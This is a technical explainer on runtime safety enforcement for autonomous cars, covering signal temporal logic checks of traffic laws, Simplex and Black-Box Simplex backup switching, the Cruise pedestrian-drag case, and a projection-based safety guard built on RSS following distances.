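*On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) points out that in the designs of Schneider and of Ligatti and colleagues, the automaton both specifies the rule and enforces it. Writing the rule as a separate formula lets engineers use it for testing, monitoring and enforcement. Driving researchers often write these formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on numerical signals over time.

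Sarwar and colleagues object that temporal logics are too coarse to capture continuous dynamics. This matters less for an enforcer placed after planning, because the planned trajectory already describes the motion and the enforcer uses the formula only to check it.

The simplest STL formulas compare a quantity with zero. For example, "speed < 90" is the same as "90 − speed > 0". Larger formulas join simple ones with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators for time. "Always[0,3]" means at every moment in the next three seconds, "eventually[0,3]" means at some moment in that period, and "A until B" means A holds up to a moment when B does. A time operator without an interval covers the rest of the trace.

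Each formula also has a robustness degree, a number saying by how much a trace meets the formula (positive) or breaks it (negative). Sun and colleagues calculate it in REDriver with these rules:

| Formula | Robustness degree |
|---|---|
| f > 0 or f ≥ 0 | f |
| f < 0 or f ≤ 0 | −f |
| f = 0 | minus the absolute value of f |
| f ≠ 0 | the absolute value of f |
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
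| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | the smallest score of A in the interval |
| eventually A | the largest score of A in the interval |

For "A until B", the value at each moment in the interval is the smaller of B's score at that moment and A's lowest score up to then. The score of "A until B" is the largest of these values. "If A, then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so its score is the larger of B's score and the negative of A's score.

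Under the rule "always (speed < 90)", with speed in km/h, the margin at each moment is 90 − speed. The robustness degree is the smallest margin in the trace, so a car with a top speed of 85 meets the rule with a robustness degree of 90 − 85 = 5. Slowing down at other moments would not change this value, because it depends only on the top speed. In REDriver, a robustness degree of zero or less counts as a violation.

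### Writing a traffic law as a formula

In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) designed a language based on STL for traffic laws. Its variables describe the road from the driver's point of view, including the colour of the light ahead, whether a stop line lies within a given distance, and whether a vehicle with priority is in front. A law written this way applies on any map and doesn't need to list every road user and position. For example, the rule for giving way at a junction without lights is that the car should stop until no vehicle with priority is ahead.

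LawBreaker's language could express 57 of the 60 articles examined in China's road traffic regulations. One exception is the duty to obey the instructions of ferry staff, which was considered too vague. Only 24 articles could be tested in the simulator, partly because its maps lacked features such as railway tracks. LawBreaker searched for traffic situations that would make Apollo break these laws and found violations of 14.

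Article 38 covers traffic lights. When the light is red, vehicles may not pass, except that a vehicle turning right may do so if it does not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. REDriver uses this formula for cars that are not turning right:

```
always (
    if   light = red
         and (D(stopline) < 2 or D(junction) < 2)
         and not (direction = right)
    then eventually[0,3] (speed < 0.5)
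)
```

D(stopline) and D(junction) are the distances in metres to the stop line and junction ahead. The formula means that if the light is red and the car is within 2 metres of either, its speed must fall below 0.5 within three seconds. A separate part covers right turns.

### From a planned trajectory to a trace

Evaluating a formula requires a value for each of its variables at each moment. REDriver takes the car's speed and direction from the plan, calculates distances from the planned positions and the map, and takes outside conditions, such as fog and the colour of the traffic light, from the predictions.

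Some variables take several steps to calculate. To decide whether a pedestrian with priority is ahead, LawBreaker, by Sun and colleagues, first calculates the area in front of the car from its position and direction. It then checks whether a pedestrian is inside that area and close enough to a crosswalk to be likely to cross. Each step involves a judgement that does not appear in the formula.

Under Article 58, a car driving in fog must have its fog lights and hazard flashers on, but the plan doesn't specify either setting. REDriver gives each a placeholder and tries every combination of on and off. The plan passes if at least one combination satisfies the rule. In the example, the fog level is 0.6 and the formula applies from 0.5 upwards, so the plan passes only with both lights on. Apollo leaves them off by default, so a later check has to switch them on in the control commands. Without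 that check, the plan could pass and the car could still drive through fog with them off.

Sun and colleagues think this search takes little computation because each unknown has only a few possible values. With two lights and five moments, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A trace of 100 moments would have 2²⁰⁰ combinations if every setting could vary freely, so a longer trace needs a shortcut, such as checking each moment separately or assuming that the lights stay as they are.

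### Scoring the red-light plan

At each moment, the red-light formula takes the largest of several values. One is the distance to the stop line minus 2. Another is the difference between the light's colour and red, where REDriver's trace codes yellow as 0, green as 1 and red as 2. The last in the table is the largest value of 0.5 − speed that the trace contains for the next three seconds. The direction also contributes a value, but it is negative throughout this trace and never affects the result.

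| Time (s) | Distance to stop line (m) | Distance − 2 | Difference from red | Best 0.5 − speed | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 42 | 1 | −5.63 | 42 |
| 2 | 30.66 | 28.66 | 2 | −4.94 | 28.66 |
| 4 | 19.17 | 17.17 | 2 | −4.59 | 17.17 |
| 6 | 8.15 | 6.15 | 2 | −3.39 | 6.15 |
| 8 | −0.75 | −2.75 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |

"Always" takes the smallest number in the last column, so the whole plan scores 0, which REDriver counts as a violation. The falling numbers give an early warning, because the score is already down to 6.15 two seconds before the car crosses the line. Sun and colleagues, who print the same scores, use a threshold of 10 in this example, so REDriver would start its repair from that point.

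### Weaknesses of the score

The score of 0 at 8 seconds does not measure how serious the violation is. A condition with an equals sign, such as "light = red", scores 0 when it is true and less than 0 when it is false, so "light = red and the car is at the line" can never score above 0. Turning this into an if-then rule reverses the sign, so the rule can never score below 0. A car that crosses the line on red at 30 m/s gets the same 0 as one that crosses at 4 m/s. The verdict is still right because REDriver counts 0 as a violation.

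The colour codes also distort the scores of lawful driving. By the printed definitions, a car crossing the line at normal speed scores 1 on green and 2 on yellow, so yellow appears safer only because its code is further from red's. A car that has stopped correctly 1 metre before a red light scores 0.5. Any car less than 12 metres from the stop line scores below 10 on this rule, whatever its speed or the colour of the light. With a threshold of 10, REDriver would therefore treat every normal approach to a junction as a possible violation. Sun and colleagues chose the thresholds for their tests by experiment, but any threshold above zero reduces transparency to some extent in return for earlier action.

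#### Metres against metres per second

The formula also compares distances with speeds. At 6 seconds, the distance part is 6.15 metres and the speed part is −3.39 metres per second, and the rule takes the larger number as if both had the same unit. The distance part would still be larger if the car were travelling at 20 metres per second, when it would have little chance of stopping.

A change of units can change which condition looks most urgent. Suppose a car must stay below 25 m/s and keep a gap of more than 10 metres, and it is travelling at 23 m/s with a gap of 13 metres. The margins are 2 for speed and 3 for the gap, so speed looks more urgent. If speed is measured in km/h, its margin becomes 7.2 and the gap looks more urgent. An enforcer that corrects the condition with the smallest margin would slow the car for a different reason in each case, or might change a different part of the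 plan.

The published definitions are not consistent about units either. LawBreaker measures speed in km/h. REDriver's list of variables gives speed in m/s, but its example with a limit of 90 uses km/h. In m/s, the margin in that example would be about 1.4 instead of 5. Both use the condition "speed < 0.5" for stopping at a red light, which means 0.5 km/h in LawBreaker and 1.8 km/h in REDriver. Dividing each margin by a typical value for that quantity would remove the units, but someone would have to choose those values. Another option is to measure every margin as the time left before a violation.

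#### Constants and permissions

The 2 metres, 3 seconds and speed of 0.5 in the formula do not come from Article 38. Sun and colleagues added them as adjustable settings, and such numbers can change what the law requires. In the last row of the plan, the car is moving at 3.89 m/s and slowing by 1.44 m/s². At that rate it would stop 2.7 seconds later, about 6 metres past the stop line. This would satisfy the formula, because the speed would fall below 0.5 within 3 seconds. The plan scores 0 only because the trace ends at 8 seconds, before the car has had time to stop.

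A more serious problem for enforcement is that some formulas turn the law's permissions into obligations. Under Article 38, a vehicle turning right may pass a red light if it does not hinder anyone. The formula requires the car's speed to rise above 0.5 within two seconds if no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is near. LawBreaker's rule for green lights has a similar requirement. This is reasonable in a test, where it exposes a car that hesitates without good reason, but in an enforcer it could push forward a car that had stopped for something the formula does not mention, such as a fallen branch or a broken-down vehicle in its lane. An engineer who reuses a formula from testing should first remove any requirement to move that is not in the law.

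## Switching to a checked backup plan

The simplest way to correct a plan that fails its check is to replace it with another, which is the idea behind the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be unsafe, normally controls the system, while a simpler backup controller that engineers have proved safe stands by. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the backup while the system can still recover. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software on running systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its purpose as limiting the advanced controller's authority without having to verify that controller. On a car, the advanced controller could be the entire planner.

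The advanced controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Auto GCAS system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed only data on the aircraft's motion and the terrain, so it would have done the same if a faulty autopilot had caused the dive.

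### Why checking the next state is too late

Like a shield, a decision module has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable, so it can't simply check whether the next state breaks a rule. A state counts as safe only if the backup can keep the system within the rules from then on. For a car approaching a wall, this means that the stopping distance must be shorter than the gap:

```
speed² / (2 · braking) < distance to the wall
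```

Engineers can calculate the full set of safe states in advance, but this becomes impractical for complicated systems. They can instead simulate the backup plan from the current state while the system is running. The simulation can be short if it ends in a state already known to be safe, such as a car stopped in a safe place. This method also adapts more easily when the surroundings change.

The decision module also needs a rule for returning control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched designs, which stay with the backup until a release condition holds, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the system is back in a safe state. To reduce unnecessary switches, the backup controller in Neural Simplex passes limited information to the advanced one, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026).

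### Black-Box Simplex

Proving the backup safe is often the hardest part. For linear systems with linear limits, engineers can calculate a backup and a switching rule together, but no direct method exists for nonlinear systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof. Both controllers can be unverified, and even wrong, because the decision module checks each backup plan before relying on it.

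The method uses a vehicle model and two functions:

```
next state      = f(x, u, w)
update(x, s, t) = t if the check accepts t, otherwise s
step(s)         = (first command of s, remaining commands of s)
```

Here x is the current state, u is the command, and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The decision module always stores a command sequence s, and t is a proposed replacement. If s has only one command left, the step function sends that command and keeps it in s, so it repeats indefinitely.

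Each cycle has five steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller builds a sequence t that starts with this command and continues with a way to reach safety.
3. The update function checks t and either stores it or keeps s.
4. The step function sends the first command of the stored sequence.
5. The vehicle moves, and the cycle repeats.

The check accepts only a permanently safe sequence of commands. A sequence is permanently safe if a vehicle that carries it out and then repeats the last command forever stays within all its limits and safety rules at every step, under any disturbances the model allows.

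#### A car that can always brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s towards a stationary lorry, and each cycle lasts one second. The backup plan is a stored sequence with a single command, "brake", which slows the car at 4 m/s² until it stops after 12² / (2 × 4) = 18 metres. The car then stays where it is with its brakes on, so the sequence is permanently safe as long as the lorry is more than 18 metres ahead when braking starts.

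When the lorry is 32 metres ahead, the planner proposes holding the current speed. The backup controller turns this into the sequence "hold speed, brake". The car would travel 12 metres in the first second and 18 metres while braking, stopping 2 metres short of the lorry. The update function accepts the sequence, and the step function sends "hold speed" and stores "brake" for later.

One second later, the lorry is 20 metres ahead and the planner again proposes to hold speed. The new sequence would still need 30 metres, so the update function rejects it and the car brakes.

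| Distance to lorry (m) | Speed (m/s) | Planner's command | Distance the new sequence needs (m) | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 12 | hold speed | 30 | hold speed |
| 32 | 12 | hold speed | 30 | hold speed |
| 20 | 12 | hold speed | 30 | brake |
| 10 | 8 | hold speed | 16 | brake |
| 4 | 4 | hold speed | 6 | brake |
| 2 | 0 | accelerate at 4 m/s² | 4 | brake |

Checking only the next state would have allowed the planner's command at 20 metres, since the car would still have been 8 metres from the lorry a second later. But stopping from 12 m/s in 8 metres requires braking at 9 m/s², more than twice what the backup plan uses. If the lorry drove away, the planner's next sequence would pass the check and the planner would regain control.

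#### The two theorems

The safety theorem has two conditions. The system must start with a permanently safe sequence stored, and the update function must accept only permanently safe sequences. If both conditions hold, the system stays safe whatever either controller outputs.

Mehmood and colleagues prove this by induction. The stored sequence is permanently safe at the start. In each cycle, the update function either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe sequence. The step function then sends the first command. The definition of permanent safety covers every allowed disturbance, so the remaining commands are permanently safe from whatever state follows. The next cycle therefore also begins with a permanently safe stored sequence.

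A decision module that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy this theorem. The transparency theorem gives conditions under which the advanced controller keeps full control:

- Every command it proposes is recoverable, meaning that a permanently safe sequence exists from the state that follows.
- The backup controller always finds a permanently safe sequence beginning with the proposed command if there is one.
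- The decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

Since the command proposed by the advanced controller is recoverable, some permanently safe sequence begins with it. The backup controller finds such a sequence, the update function accepts it, and the step function sends its first command, which is the proposed one. The proof requires a single sequence that works for every disturbance, because one stored plan would not be enough if different gusts of wind required different recoveries.

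Real backup controllers and decision modules rarely meet these conditions fully. When they don't, the system intervenes more often than necessary but remains safe. The same applies if a controller crashes or the check takes too long, because the decision module can keep using the stored sequence.

### Tests with robots and aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, robots started around a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to swap sides while staying more than 1.7 units apart. Both controllers planned by optimisation, and the researchers weakened them by limiting their optimisation steps. The backup controller sent the robots outwards from the circle. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected the proposed sequence 10 times. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

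The second simulation used a detailed F-16 model, with each aircraft flying straight across a circle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks that compressed ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The designers of ACAS Xu had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft, so its behaviour with more than two was uncertain. The table compares using these networks directly with using them inside Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

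| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone (ft) | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 |

In the four-aircraft case, both systems were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further from their intended routes. Black-Box Simplex intervened only as much as the 1,500-foot limit required, but its margins can be very thin. With 15 aircraft the margin was 6 inches, so a small modeling error could have broken the limit.

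Calculating every position that seven robots could reach took only about 1.5 milliseconds with sensor noise and 2 milliseconds with disturbances to their motion. The aircraft simulation ran at about 55 times real time per aircraft on a laptop. At that speed, one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between decisions, while crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. A real system would probably need faster code or several processors to avoid falling back on stored plans much of the time.

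### What the guarantee assumes

The vehicle model has to be accurate, or at least include a margin for error. Hobbs and colleagues point out that guarantees derived from a model are invalid if the real system differs from it significantly. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) gives the example of a car driving from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch. In the lorry example, if the road allowed braking of only 3 m/s², the car would need 24 metres to stop instead of 18. It would still begin braking 20 metres from the lorry, so it would hit the lorry at almost 5 m/s. A decision module that allowed for the weaker braking would have started one second earlier, at 32 metres, and stopped the car in time. On dry roads, though, that module would brake earlier than necessary.

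The model must also assume limits on what other road users can do. This was easy in the tests, because one system controlled all the robots or aircraft. On a street, a pedestrian 3 metres from the car's lane could reach it in 1.5 seconds at 2 m/s, while a car travelling at 12 m/s needs 3 seconds to stop. The car could hardly drive past a busy pavement if the decision module allowed for every pedestrian stepping out, but if it assumes that they stay on the pavement, the guarantee fails when one doesn't. The update function doesn't recheck the stored sequence, so the decision module may continue with a plan that is no longer safe after an event the model doesn't allow for.

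The system needs a safe plan from the start. A parked car has one because it can stay parked, but a car that takes over from a human driver at speed, or restarts its software while moving, may not have one.

Finally, the last state has to stay safe, which is easy to get wrong. The check in the robot test was flawed because it assumed that robots could never collide if their straight paths ahead did not cross. A fast robot could still pass within one unit of a slow robot moving away from the fast one's path, and the test counted anything under 1.7 units as a collision. No such collision happened in the reported runs, but the safety theorem does not rule one out, because the check could accept a sequence that was not permanently safe.

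Even if all these assumptions hold, a fault can affect the advanced controller, the backup and the decision module at once. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* lists shared sensors, power, processors and memory among the things a safety case for a Simplex system must examine.

### When the fallback does harm

A car's usual fallback is to stop, either in its lane or at the side of the road. Mehmood and colleagues suggest steering to the side and stopping as a safe sequence. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise seriously injured a pedestrian while performing a similar maneuver.

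A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About 0.05 seconds later it began to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

A report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator includes an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent of a collision between a Cruise car and a pedestrian. Just before the impact, the LiDAR sensors used to locate the collision could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It would have chosen an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it chose to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in the stored map, the software treated the position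 as unsuitable and the car moved on. The car stopped only after the pedestrian's body made the car's wheels turn at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault.

Exponent's analysis does not indicate that Cruise used Simplex, but the pullover was a fallback, and checking it in advance might not have helped. If the check had used the same wrong position for the pedestrian, the path would probably have appeared clear. Staying still required much less information. The car was stationary with a person underneath it, and any movement could injure her further.

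Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car should have waited for its remote operators. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the pullover was already under way. He also criticises the industry term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state these manoeuvres aim for, because the definition does not require the risk to be as low as possible. He suggests that the design may have been a response to public criticism of robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic.

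Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 vehicle systems. The company changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in this situation. It estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles by then, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault earlier.

Cruise also had a graded set of fallbacks for faults in the car itself.

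| Condition of the car | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| Fault that reduces driving performance | Pull over to a safe place and park |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

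This ranking is sensible for mechanical and software faults, because the car attempts less when it has less control. But the ranking is based only on what the car can still do. After a collision, the choice also depends on how much the car can detect of its surroundings, and staying still may be safer even if the car is working perfectly.

### Commands that are safe now but ruin the trip

A car that stops whenever safety is uncertain may never reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies the related problem of commands that are safe to drive but make the trip impossible to complete. A planner might skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or choose a detour that uses up the remaining fuel, even though the car never comes near another car.

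The monitor simulates each command several steps ahead and tracks both the car's motion and the progress of the trip. It rejects the command if any predicted step breaks a driving-safety limit or makes the trip impossible to complete. After a rejection, a fallback controller follows the lane and slows the car down.

They tested the monitor in a highway simulator with deliberate faults in the planner's commands, using 108 runs for each method. The faulty planner completed 44% of its trips both without a monitor and with a conventional Simplex design that checked only driving safety. The new monitor raised this to 73%. A monitor that checked only the current state of the trip detected many of the faults but left the completion rate at 44%, because it usually reacted too late. Looking one step ahead gave 52%, and looking four steps ahead gave 72%, with about a third as many switches to the fallback.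 Looking further ahead made little difference.

In all 30 remaining failures, the monitor had already switched to the fallback, and in 24 of them the car also failed on driving safety. One likely reason is that the algorithm simulates the planner's command but not the fallback that replaces it. Black-Box Simplex would have checked the fallback before switching to it and kept an earlier plan available.

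### Recovering instead of only stopping

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that searches for a way to continue when the planner's trajectories fail their check. It works with existing learned planners without retraining. A separate perception module compares camera and LiDAR data to find missed or falsely detected objects. A rule-based verifier then scores each proposed trajectory for collisions, staying on the road, lane keeping and progress, and applies some other rules.

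If no trajectory passes, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chooses a manoeuvre from a fixed library that includes braking, creeping forward, steering around an obstacle and reversing. The software calculates several versions of the manoeuvre, and the verifier checks them. If they all fail, the model receives the reasons and tries a different type of manoeuvre. It has at most three attempts, after which the car brakes.

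The researchers tested the system on Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark of unusual driving situations. The table shows the effect of adding each part to a planner called SparseDriveV2.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the verifier and extra perception | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery planning as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
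| Full system with perfect perception | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The verifier alone prevented most collisions but slightly reduced the number of successful routes, because the car could only brake when its plan failed. Recovery planning raised the success rate by more than 9 percentage points but almost tripled collisions compared with braking. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the collisions are, which these figures don't measure. Choosing manoeuvres at random was worse than braking on both measures, so the benefit came from choosing a suitable manoeuvre rather than simply from having more options.

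The full system also did better than six other runtime methods, including safe-distance braking and a monitor that slowed the car when the planner was uncertain. All six completed fewer routes than the planner alone. But the researchers let these methods replace the planner's trajectory only if their own scored higher. In one example, a braking request didn't score high enough, and the car hit animals crossing the road. A braking system that could always override the planner might have avoided more collisions.

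*AutoAgent0* has no equivalent of the safety theorem. Its verifier accepts a trajectory that scores above a threshold, which does not prove that the car will still be safe when the manoeuvre ends. One request to the default vision-language model took 4.8 seconds on average, and a car travelling at 12 m/s would cover 57 metres in that time. On a real road, the car would therefore have to be stopped, or following a checked plan, before the search began.

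## Correcting the final driving command

Switching to a backup discards the whole rejected command, even if only part of it was unsafe. If a planner steers correctly through a bend but accelerates too hard, the backup replaces both its steering and its throttle. Projection is a milder correction in which the enforcer works out which commands satisfy all the active limits, then sends the one nearest to the planner's proposal. If the proposal already satisfies the limits, the enforcer sends it unchanged.

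Control engineers often call this kind of enforcer a safety filter. Its simplest form is clamping, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as a way to respect actuator limits. If steering commands must lie between −1 and 1, a command of 1.3 becomes 1. Traffic makes the problem harder because the safe limits change from moment to moment.

### A guard for a trained driving network

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) attached a projecting enforcer to TransFuser v6 (TFv6) without retraining the network. TFv6 is an end-to-end driving model that uses cameras, LiDAR and radar to predict a path and a target speed. The system is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines a neural network with explicit rules.

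The guard represents each driving command as two numbers between −1 and 1, a longitudinal command u and a steering command s. The longitudinal command is the throttle minus the brake, so −1 is full braking and 1 is full throttle. Merging the two pedals loses no useful commands, because a car doesn't need to accelerate and brake at once. It also makes every rule about speed an upper limit on u.

In each cycle, the guard reads the scene, reasons about it with five rules and restricts the command.

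#### Reading the scene

The guard uses the proposed command, the detected objects, a labelled overhead map of the surroundings, the radar returns and the planned waypoints. It combines camera and radar data because radar measures an object's speed directly but does not identify its type, which cameras help to do.

The detections, the map and the waypoints come from the network's intermediate outputs. TFv6 is therefore only partly a black box to the guard, which needs these outputs but not the details of how the network calculates them. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that many modern driving networks already provide such outputs, and that engineers could add them to others without changing the driving policy. However, the added parts would need training and access to the network's internal features, and the supplier of a closed product may not allow that access.

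#### The five rules

| Rule | When it applies | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A solid obstacle lies on the planned path | Throttle at first, then braking if the gap becomes unsafe |
| Speed limit | The car is too fast for an urban road | Throttle, with mild braking if necessary |
| Red light | The light is red and the remaining distance is too short to continue safely | Braking towards a full stop |
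| Pedestrian | Someone is in the crossing area ahead or about to enter it | Early braking |
| Steering | The requested turn is too sharp for the car's speed | Steering range |

The collision rule considers only obstacles inside a corridor around the planned waypoints. A fixed box in front of the car would often include parked cars at the kerb and oncoming traffic on bends, causing needless braking. The corridor narrows when the waypoints show that the car is already going around an obstacle, so that the guard doesn't block the manoeuvre, but a badly planned swerve could also narrow it.

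The rule checks this corridor in two ways. The first combines the objects the network has recognised with their speed from radar. The second uses radar alone, so it can detect an animal or debris that the network never learned to recognise. The guard applies the stricter of the two resulting limits.

### Safe gaps and stopping distances

The collision rule takes its safe gap from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving from the company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argue that no car can rule out every accident, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it. A car can only take reasonable care, which requires assumptions about the worst other drivers will do.

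When one car follows another, RSS assumes that the lead car may suddenly brake at a rate b_lead. The following car may still accelerate at a rate a during its response time ρ, then brakes at a rate of at least b. If v is the following car's speed and v_lead is the lead car's, the smallest safe gap is:

```
v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − v_lead² / (2·b_lead)
```

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. When the actual gap is shorter than the safe gap, the following car must brake at b or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

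Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this response prevents rear-end collisions. The following car starts with a safe gap. When the gap becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for the required response, so the cars cannot collide before the gap is safe again or the following car has stopped. The same argument applies each later time the gap becomes unsafe. The proof assumes that the lead car never reverses or brakes harder than b_lead.

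The guard uses a shorter formula, with an actuation delay δ in place of the response time:

```
safe gap = v² / (2·b) − v_lead² / (2·b_lead) + v·δ
```

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s behind a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, and the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the safe gap is 18.75 − 6.25 + 4.5 = 17 metres.

This formula omits acceleration during the delay. If the car could accelerate at 3 m/s² for those 0.3 seconds, the RSS formula would require about 19.5 metres. The guard partly compensates by blocking the throttle whenever an obstacle on the path is not clearly pulling away.

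The assumed braking rates also matter. If the vehicle ahead braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the car would start 1.25 metres too close and hit it at almost 4 m/s. Assuming the vehicle could stop instantly would cover this case but increase the gap to 23.25 metres. Making this assumption about every car ahead would disrupt the normal flow of traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values.

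For an oncoming vehicle, the guard calculates the required gap from the closing speed instead of the car's own speed, and does not subtract the other vehicle's braking distance. If both travel at 10 m/s, the required gap is 20² / 12 + 20 × 0.3 = 39.3 metres. The car could then stop about 8 metres from the other vehicle even if the other driver had not braked yet. That driver would still have to stop or steer away to avoid a collision.

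#### From a distance to a command

The other longitudinal rules convert a distance into a speed, and the speed into a limit on u:

```
safe speed = √(2 · braking rate · distance)
limit on u = (safe speed − current speed) / scaling speed
```

The guard keeps this limit between −1 and 1. For a hazard 20 metres ahead and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the safe speed is √200, or about 14.14 m/s. If the car is travelling at 16 m/s and the scaling speed is 5 m/s, the limit on u is (14.14 − 16) / 5 ≈ −0.37.

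Each rule adapts the formula to its own hazard. The red-light rule uses the distance to the stop line minus a buffer, and it restricts the car less when the network's confidence about the light is low. The pedestrian rule uses the worst-case closing speed, and the speed rule uses the urban limit.

The steering rule comes from a simple model that treats the car as a bicycle. At a given steering angle, sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed cuts the permitted steering to a quarter. The steering limit never drops below a fixed minimum, which keeps the car steerable, but at high enough speeds this minimum allows more sideways acceleration than the rule is meant to allow.

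### The quadratic program

The guard now has a set of limits and a proposed command (u₀, s₀). It finds the nearest permitted command by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared quantity to minimise and straight-line limits:

```
minimise    ½ · [(u − u₀)² + (s − s₀)²]
subject to  every active limit on u and s
```

If the network proposes (0.6, 0.1) and the only active limit is u ≤ −0.37, the guard outputs (−0.37, 0.1), replacing the throttle with moderate braking and leaving the steering unchanged. Full braking, (−1, 0.1), would also satisfy the limit but is further from the proposal.

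Each of the five rules limits only one of the two numbers, so the guard could get the same answer without an optimiser, by lowering u to its strictest limit and limiting s to its permitted range. A quadratic program becomes useful when a rule links the two, for example to account for hard braking leaving the tyres less grip for turning. Suppose a rule required u + s to be at most 0.5, and the network proposed (0.6, 0.3). The nearest permitted command is (0.4, 0.1), which changes both numbers by 0.2. This distance measure treats a change in steering as equal to the same change in throttle, although they affect the car very differently. An engineer could give changes in steering more weight.

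The longitudinal limits never conflict, because each only sets a maximum for u and meeting the lowest one satisfies them all. RSS's rules don't conflict either when a car follows others in a single lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that they could if cars also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because a car might then have to accelerate and brake at once. However, because the guard only sets maximums, it can never accelerate the car out of danger, for instance to clear a level crossing.

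#### Whether the car actually stops

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the corrections as safe by construction, but the formula for u doesn't guarantee a stop. Stopping from 16 m/s within 20 metres requires braking at 6.4 m/s². If full braking gives 8 m/s² and the brakes respond in proportion to the command, a command of −0.37 gives only about 3 m/s². The limit becomes stricter as the hazard gets closer, but if the network keeps outputting throttle commands, the car will still be moving at about 7 m/s after 20 metres.

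The actual guard has a larger safety margin because it subtracts a buffer from the distance and the collision rule has a separate emergency limit at close range. Its safety therefore depends on the buffer size and the chosen scaling speed as well as the physics of stopping.

### What the guard achieved

The researchers tested the guard on Fail2Drive (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), the benchmark also used for *AutoAgent0*. It consists of 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a familiar situation and the other an unfamiliar version of it. For example, an animal may cross the road instead of a pedestrian, or hay bales may block the road. In one type of scene, a wall across the road usually has a photograph of a road on it, and the four strongest learned models in the Fail2Drive study all scored zero on this type.

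TFv6 drove the routes with and without the guard, three times each. Success Rate is the percentage of routes completed without a serious fault. Driving Score measures progress along the route, with a penalty for each infraction. The table also includes results from Bench2Drive, whose scenarios TFv6 handles well.

| Test | Driving Score without guard | Driving Score with guard | Success Rate without guard | Success Rate with guard |
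|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar scenes | 79.5 | 80.0 | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Fail2Drive, familiar scenes | 90.2 | 86.7 | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Bench2Drive | 94.5 | 89 | 99.0% | 94.8% |

On unfamiliar scenes, the guard raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points. In two examples from Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, it stopped the car from accelerating into an unfamiliar object and a painted wall. In both cases the radar detected something solid that the network had not recognised.

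Collisions fell in every category, but the car also drove too slowly on many more routes.

| Event on unfamiliar scenes | Routes without guard | Routes with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
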